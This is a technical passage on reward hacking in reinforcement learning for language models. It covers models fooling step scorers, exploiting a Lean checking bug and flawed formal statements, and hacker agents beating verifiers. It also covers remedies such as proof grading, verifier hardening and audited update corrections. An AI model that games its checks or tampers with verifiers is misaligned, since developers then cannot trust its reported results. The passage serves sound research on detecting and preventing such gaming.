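Tool calls seem easier to score than reasoning, because they have a fixed form. ToolRL, a method from 2025, compares an agent's calls with reference calls and gives separate credit for choosing the right tool, naming the right parameters and filling in the right values. An agent that chooses the right tool but enters the wrong date gets more reward than one that chooses the wrong tool.

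Rewarding an agent for matching the steps in a reference solution works well when there is only one sensible way to do the task. If the agent could find the same fact in two databases, the reference will usually contain only one of them, and the reward will penalise the other. Rewarding the share of required calls an agent makes lets it get full marks by making every call it can think of, unless extra calls are penalised.

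*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes using a program to check each step against rules derived from the declared types of that step's inputs and outputs. This requires neither step labels nor a learned scorer, and the check can be complete within its scope. But this check would also accept a pointless web search with a properly formatted query, because the search has the right types.

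Deciding whether a call was useful is harder. The same paper notes that the correctness of an agent's action often isn't clear-cut, so developers estimate it from the eventual outcome. This estimate has the same weakness as sampled continuations, because it can credit a step that made no difference. If an agent answers the remainder question correctly 90% of the time with or without a web search, a continuation score taken after the search will be 0.9, and a reward based on that score will be high even though the search didn't help.

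For agents that retrieve documents, *PRO-Step* uses a scorer that judges at each step whether the reasoning is valid and whether the retrieved passages support it. The scorer writes an explanation before giving its verdict. Checking support should catch an agent that answers from memory and ignores what it found, but not one that copies the answer from a leaked answer key, because the retrieved page does support that answer.

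Some developers introduce rewards in stages, first for well-formed calls and later for correct answers. This is often called progressive reward shaping, but it isn't potential-based unless the early bonuses are eventually subtracted. With GRPO, even a tiny bonus for form also produces a full-sized update on hard questions where every attempt fails, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a question fail and two of them contain a well-formed call, worth a bonus of 0.1. The mean reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so each of the two gets an advantage of about +1.7. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantage.

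### Gaming the step scorer

During training, an agent can discover a learned scorer's mistakes, and the way developers combine the step scores affects which mistakes increase its reward. If they add the scores, a sound solution with five steps at 0.9 each gets 4.5, while a padded one with twelve steps at 0.8 each gets 9.6. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives a related reason for avoiding sums: adding imperfect scores magnifies their errors, and a model can exploit steps whose scores are too high.

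Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that when a policy was trained against a process reward model, 43% of its reward gain disappeared once its responses were rephrased. They take this as evidence that such models reward surface form over logical validity.

In the original experiment, reported in *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only a step scorer's output as the reward. The scorer was a Skywork model of the same size. They then tested the trained model on the 2025 competition and had another model reword its solutions without changing the mathematics.

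| Solutions | Average score from the step scorer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. The usual effect of rewording can't easily explain this drop, since rephrasing typical solutions lowered the score by only 0.02 on average in a separate test on a larger version of the scorer.

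The 43% measures only how much of the gain depended on wording, so it understates how much of the gain was undeserved. Accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%, even as the reward passed 0.8. The model had learned to write elaborate solutions that were still wrong, and much of what earned the reward still earned it after rewording, so the other 57% of the gain is not evidence of better reasoning.

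The figure also comes from one small scorer and one small model, on problems the model almost never solved. With so few correct solutions to reinforce, exploiting the scorer was almost the only way to increase the reward. A stronger model on easier problems might have done better.

Tiwari and colleagues repeated the training with a second scorer, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that looks for the first wrong step. They used the lowest step score as the reward, which removes the benefit of padding. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The trained model's entire response to every problem was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so the scorer had nothing to penalise.

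Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. One 100-token string raised the smaller Skywork scorer's average from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight new solutions, but none worked reliably on the Qwen scorer, which might have suggested that it was safer. Reinforcement learning found a weakness in the Qwen scorer that the search had missed, because the search could only add text to a flawed solution, while the model being trained could leave the solution out.

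The question also had little effect on either scorer's ratings. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted it and left only the solution, the average score fell by 0.07 for the Qwen scorer and 0.20 for the larger Skywork one. Without the question, a scorer can still check whether one line follows from the last, but not whether the solution answers what was asked.

Other experiments ended in similar collapses. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tested three step scorers as the reward for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, without any final-answer labels. All three runs collapsed within 30 to 40 updates, with accuracy falling from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2%. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% after a step scorer replaced the answer check, and warns against relying on learned step scorers as the main reward.

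These failures all occurred when the step scorer was the main or only source of reward, so they are weaker evidence against combining step scores with answer checks. *VeriGate* keeps the answer check and uses the step scorer only when every attempt in a group has failed. Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided the hacking. It provides a training signal on questions where GRPO would otherwise have none, but it does so by reinforcing the wrong answer whose steps score highest.

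Zhu and colleagues' reward, by contrast, counts the steps only when the answer is correct. Neither a polished but wrong solution nor the empty sentence that fooled the Qwen scorer would then earn anything. But the model still learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails, and a model that has guessed correctly can still increase its reward by writing a derivation that fools the scorer.

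## Making the final check cover more of the work

Scoring the steps requires a judge, which an agent can learn to fool. Other remedies keep a single reward at the end but make it harder to earn by a shortcut. The developer can ask for more than a bare answer, such as a full proof, or test the answer more thoroughly before accepting it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Suppose the agent must answer the remainder question by submitting a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, that the remainder is 14. A small program called the kernel checks every inference, and the agent earns a reward only if the kernel accepts them all. The agent can still start with a guess, but it must prove the guess to earn the reward.

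*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes Goedel-Code-Prover, which proves that programs are correct by splitting each theorem into smaller goals. Its eight-billion-parameter model learned first from worked examples and then through GRPO, with the results of Lean's proof checks as the reward. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) takes its reward from a server that checks many proofs in parallel and detects "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

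A proof can be valid without using the method the problem's author wanted. Lean can prove some statements by calculation, so an agent might have it add up the 83 squares instead of using the formula. The proof would still establish the answer, as multiplying out the six primes did in the earlier example.

A more serious gap is that the kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced mechanical evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These totals count some problems more than once because the variants overlap.

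Some defects in formal statements make the reward easier to earn. One statement covered an inequality but left out the problem's second half, which asked when the two sides are equal. Another had assumptions that contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could pass without doing the intended mathematics. Lean's conventions can change a problem's meaning too. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 when both are natural numbers. Other defects make a statement false, and then an agent can earn the reward only by exploiting the checking software.

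Such exploits have happened in Lean, where versions before 4.20.0 could report success for a proof that had never passed the kernel's normal check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

An agent that writes its own formal statement can also choose one that is easy to prove. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) prevents this by having a separate agent write the statement first and then freezing it, although that agent may still write the wrong statement. The tool Lean Comparator rejects any proof that contains "sorry" or relies on unapproved axioms.

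Lean can also replace the answer key. Gupta and Joshi's method takes the most common answer among a model's attempts and rewards it only if Lean verifies a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with the true answers. Translating answers into Lean introduces mistakes, and about 15% of the answers that passed were wrong. An attempt that only guessed the common answer would also be rewarded.

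### Grading proofs written in prose

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary prose, which the kernel can't check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs and used the grade as the final reward.

They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had an earlier model attempt them, and asked experts to score a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The grader learned to list a proof's flaws and give it a score s′. If the experts' score was s and the grader followed the required format, it earned

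1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward has the same weakness as any final-answer reward, because a grader can give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in its scores, although those ratings came from the meta-verifier.

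The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is now the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. With m equal to 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Grader's score | Model's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
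| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting that a proof fails earns more than claiming that it works, and fixing the flaw earns the most.

As the model improved, its errors became harder for people to label. Shao and colleagues ran the grader on each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm the flaws it reported. The proof then received the lowest score backed by enough confirmed reports, or a 1 if none of the runs found a real flaw. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

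The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grader. Achieving them took a lot of computation at test time. On the hardest problems, the model started with 64 candidate proofs, each graded 64 times, and revised them for up to 16 rounds. We can't tell how much the graded reward contributed without a comparison model that used the same amount of computation but was trained only on final answers.

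Repeated grading works well if the mistakes are independent. A grader that misses a certain flaw 80% of the time has less than one chance in a million of missing it in 64 independent readings. But a grader that can't identify why the step is wrong may miss the flaw every time. Gupta and Joshi review evidence suggesting that such correlated mistakes matter. In one study, nine leading judges agreed in their mistakes so often that they were worth about two independent votes. In another, the share of wrong solutions that a grader caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the solutions got stronger.

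Developers can also train a judge on the outputs that have fooled it. In one experiment in the same survey, this cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and eliminated collapses, which had occurred eight times without it. A new search still found strings that made the retrained judges accept wrong answers between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### Testing whether an answer survives changes

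If an agent guesses, it may give a different answer when it tries again from the same reasoning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to design a reward for models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*. Guessing is a particular problem with such questions. On a set of geometry problems, training raised accuracy by 12.0 points when the model had to produce the answer, but by only 5.6 points when it could choose from a list.

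In self-consistency sampling, the model first writes a complete attempt. The training system cuts the reasoning partway through, adds a small amount of random noise to the image, and has the model finish again. It repeats this several times with different amounts of noise. If N new endings contain |A| different answers, the attempt earns a bonus of

c × (N − |A|)/N,

where c sets the size of the bonus. The system adds this to the usual rewards for a correct answer and the right format. With four endings, the bonus is 0.75c if they all agree and 0 if they all differ. A model that guesses afresh among four options each time will give about 2.7 different answers on average, for a bonus of about 0.32c.

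The method assumes that sound reasoning always leads to the same option and that faulty reasoning leads to different ones. The first assumption is roughly right for easy questions, but the second is wrong for many of the shortcuts in earlier sections. An agent that always picks option C, or copies an answer it saw in the prompt, is perfectly consistent and gets the full bonus. An honest agent that often makes slips in the last few steps would get a smaller bonus than the copier. TRACE, the detector that forces early answers, would flag the copying agent.

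Across six benchmarks, the bonus raised the average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others. The gain was 1.7 to 2.0 points with two other algorithms and 0.9 with GRPO. With RLOO, the bonus also raised the accuracy of a smaller model by 3.2 points and that of a different, eight-billion-parameter model by 1.6. Cutting the reasoning alone raised accuracy by 5.2 points, and adding noise alone raised it by 5.0. Wang and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions. Because the gain with GRPO was so small, the 7.7-point gain seems a poor guide to what most developers could expect.

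### Repairing the verifier before training

The renaming test and the stronger coding tests showed that a developer can close some gaps in a verifier before training starts. The hard part is finding the gaps and closing them without rejecting honest work.

One approach is to generate many kinds of wrong answers and see which ones pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tested a deliberately lax mathematics checker this way, and it accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring the response to mark its final answer reduced that to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to 0. A checker for tool calls initially accepted 87% of wrong answers and needed five extra checks to reach 0. Checking the values the agent entered produced the largest improvement. The zeros apply only to the kinds of error the paper tested.

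An audit can also show which tasks need attention. Zhang checked only 16 programs per exercise before training, but the results predicted well the exercises on which programs would later earn the reward despite failing the extra tests (rank correlation 0.80). Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of those rewards.

Tests added to repair a check need testing too. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches, and 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct fix. Discarding those tests wasn't enough, because some of the others failed to catch the wrong patch. In 16 of the 42 cases that running the code could settle, a judge wrongly predicted that a test would catch the wrong patch. Only one of the seven tasks the judge reported as repaired actually was. Running every test on both the correct fix and the wrong patch worked better,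 yielding working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one agent's training data.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the whole cycle with three agents. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, a fixer blocks the method it used, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that it can still be solved. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. On KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, the success rate of publicly known attacks fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%. The KernelBench tasks all use the same verifier, so one repair can protect them all.

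For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved money by replacing the solver with a single reference solution. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading code, and no one noticed because the reference solution didn't use it.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that first moves the verifier into a separate environment and copies over only the files it needs to grade, so the agent can no longer tamper with it directly. Each repair must then pass a review, and the repaired verifier must accept a stored set of honest solutions and allow a fresh solver to succeed. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made the repairs, and Claude Opus 5 tested them on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

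| Verifier | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that worked, verifier hidden | Attacks that worked, verifier visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, with validation | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without validation | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Repeated repair, with validation | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

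Skipping validation made a single repair stronger but lowered honest success by more than ten points. Repeated repair blocked more attacks and lowered honest success much less. Even so, an attacker that could read the final verifier beat it in most attempts. Agents in training usually can't read the verifier, but they get feedback over thousands of attempts, so the last column may be relevant to them.

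Both hacker-fixer studies measured whether a model told to cheat could succeed, but neither trained agents on the repaired tasks. In the training comparisons described earlier, stronger tests helped Liu's coding agent but made almost no difference to Zhang's small models. If a developer can make only some repairs, the multiplication experiment suggests starting with errors shared by many tasks.

### Why the rewards alone can't expose accepted errors

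All of these repairs bring in information from outside the training run. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that some such information is necessary. They assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct answer, along with some wrong ones. Let p be the share of all answers it accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

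p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

For example, acceptance might rise from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from a third to a half. The agent would then earn more reward even though its correct answers had fallen from 40% to 35% of the total.

Whether q rises depends on how updates affect three groups: correct answers (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected answers (N). Let s_G be the direction that most increases the log-probability of a correct answer, and define s_H and s_N in the same way. Then q grows exactly when

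(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative and grows as errors become more common, so an increase in errors can lead to further increases. The first term can reinforce or reverse this effect. It is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors. With one answer in each group and separate scores, the rule reduces to the earlier one for two answers that both earn the reward, and the more common answer becomes even more common.

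The rewards can't show which answers are wrong. For example, suppose two developers give an agent the same prompt for a program that sorts a list. Developer A wants repeated items kept and developer B wants them removed, but neither mentions this in the prompt. Their verifiers use the same test lists, none of which has a repeat, so each verifier accepts both a program that keeps repeats and one that removes them.

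Each developer's agent starts with the same probabilities, and the table shows how fast the probabilities change at the start of training. The last two columns include a correction based on audits.

| Program | Starting share | Reward from both verifiers | No audits | A's audits | B's audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps repeats | 30% | 1 | +0.063 | +0.148 | −0.022 |
| Removes repeats | 20% | 1 | +0.032 | −0.053 | +0.117 |
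| Fails the tests | 50% | 0 | −0.095 | −0.095 | −0.095 |

Without audits, the two developers see the same attempts, rewards and updates, even though the program that one considers correct is an error to the other. A monitor that labels accepted programs using only these records must therefore be wrong for one of them. It also can't establish that errors exist, because a third developer who doesn't care about repeats would see the same records and have no accepted errors.

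Changing the update doesn't help either, because any correction that makes "removes repeats" less likely helps A and harms B. Moya and colleagues show that the KL penalty can't avoid this tradeoff, because it doesn't use information about which answers are correct.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible definition of correctness, but some detectors can still work. A judge that reads the chain of thought relies on knowledge of the task, and TRACE assumes that shortcuts produce early answers. Both methods work as long as their assumptions hold.

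### Correcting the update with audited answers

An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is really correct. Let g be the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of the audited errors fastest. Subtracting h from the update would discourage those errors, but it could also slow progress on correct answers that use the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of h that points along g. The new update is

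g − λ × (h − ((h · g)/‖g‖²) × g),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because the correction is at right angles to g, the acceptance rate initially rises exactly as fast as before. Accepted answers are either correct or errors, so whatever the correction takes from the errors it gives to the correct answers. The table uses λ = 3. A weaker correction of λ = 2 would be enough for A but not for B, whose unwanted program starts out more common and has more pressure behind it.

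They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, using a task in which the model replaces digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning but a correct ending. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

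This test favoured the method because the model had one obvious way to cheat and used it often from the start, and the audits were always right. The theorem behind the method assumes that audits cover every kind of error the policy makes, but rare errors are easy to miss. If one in 1,000 accepted answers uses a certain trick, a random audit of 500 has only a 39% chance of including an example.

Another experiment suggests that occasional correct rewards are less effective than a targeted correction. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira's team replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they used the perfect verifier every 10 updates, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it every two updates. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger word.

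### Costs and remaining gaps

The methods differ in when the developer has to pay for them and in which shortcuts still earn the reward.

| Method | Main cost | Shortcuts that can still earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proofs | Writing formal statements that match the problems | Exploiting a badly written statement, copying a proof |
| Graded proofs | Expert labels, then many readings of each proof | Arguments that fool the grader, copying a proof |
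| Self-consistency sampling | Several extra endings for each attempt | Any habit that gives the same answer every time |
| Verifier repair | Searching for gaps and testing repairs before training | Guessing or copying a correct answer |
| Audited answers | Correctness labels throughout training | Errors too rare to appear in the audits |

Repairing a verifier can be cheap per task. Rajan's basic repair loop cost $3.60 in model calls for 11 coding tasks, although most of the repairs it reported didn't work. Audits are likely to cost the most when people have to do them, because each new batch of attempts may need fresh labels. Checking proofs in Lean takes little human effort once the statements are written, but few tasks outside mathematics and programming have a precise statement to prove.

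The first four methods would not detect a needless web search on the remainder question, because the search changes neither the answer nor the proof. Audits could detect it if auditors read the whole trajectory and counted the search as an error. The correction to the update would work the same way, but each label would take longer to produce, and auditors would have to agree on which searches were needless.
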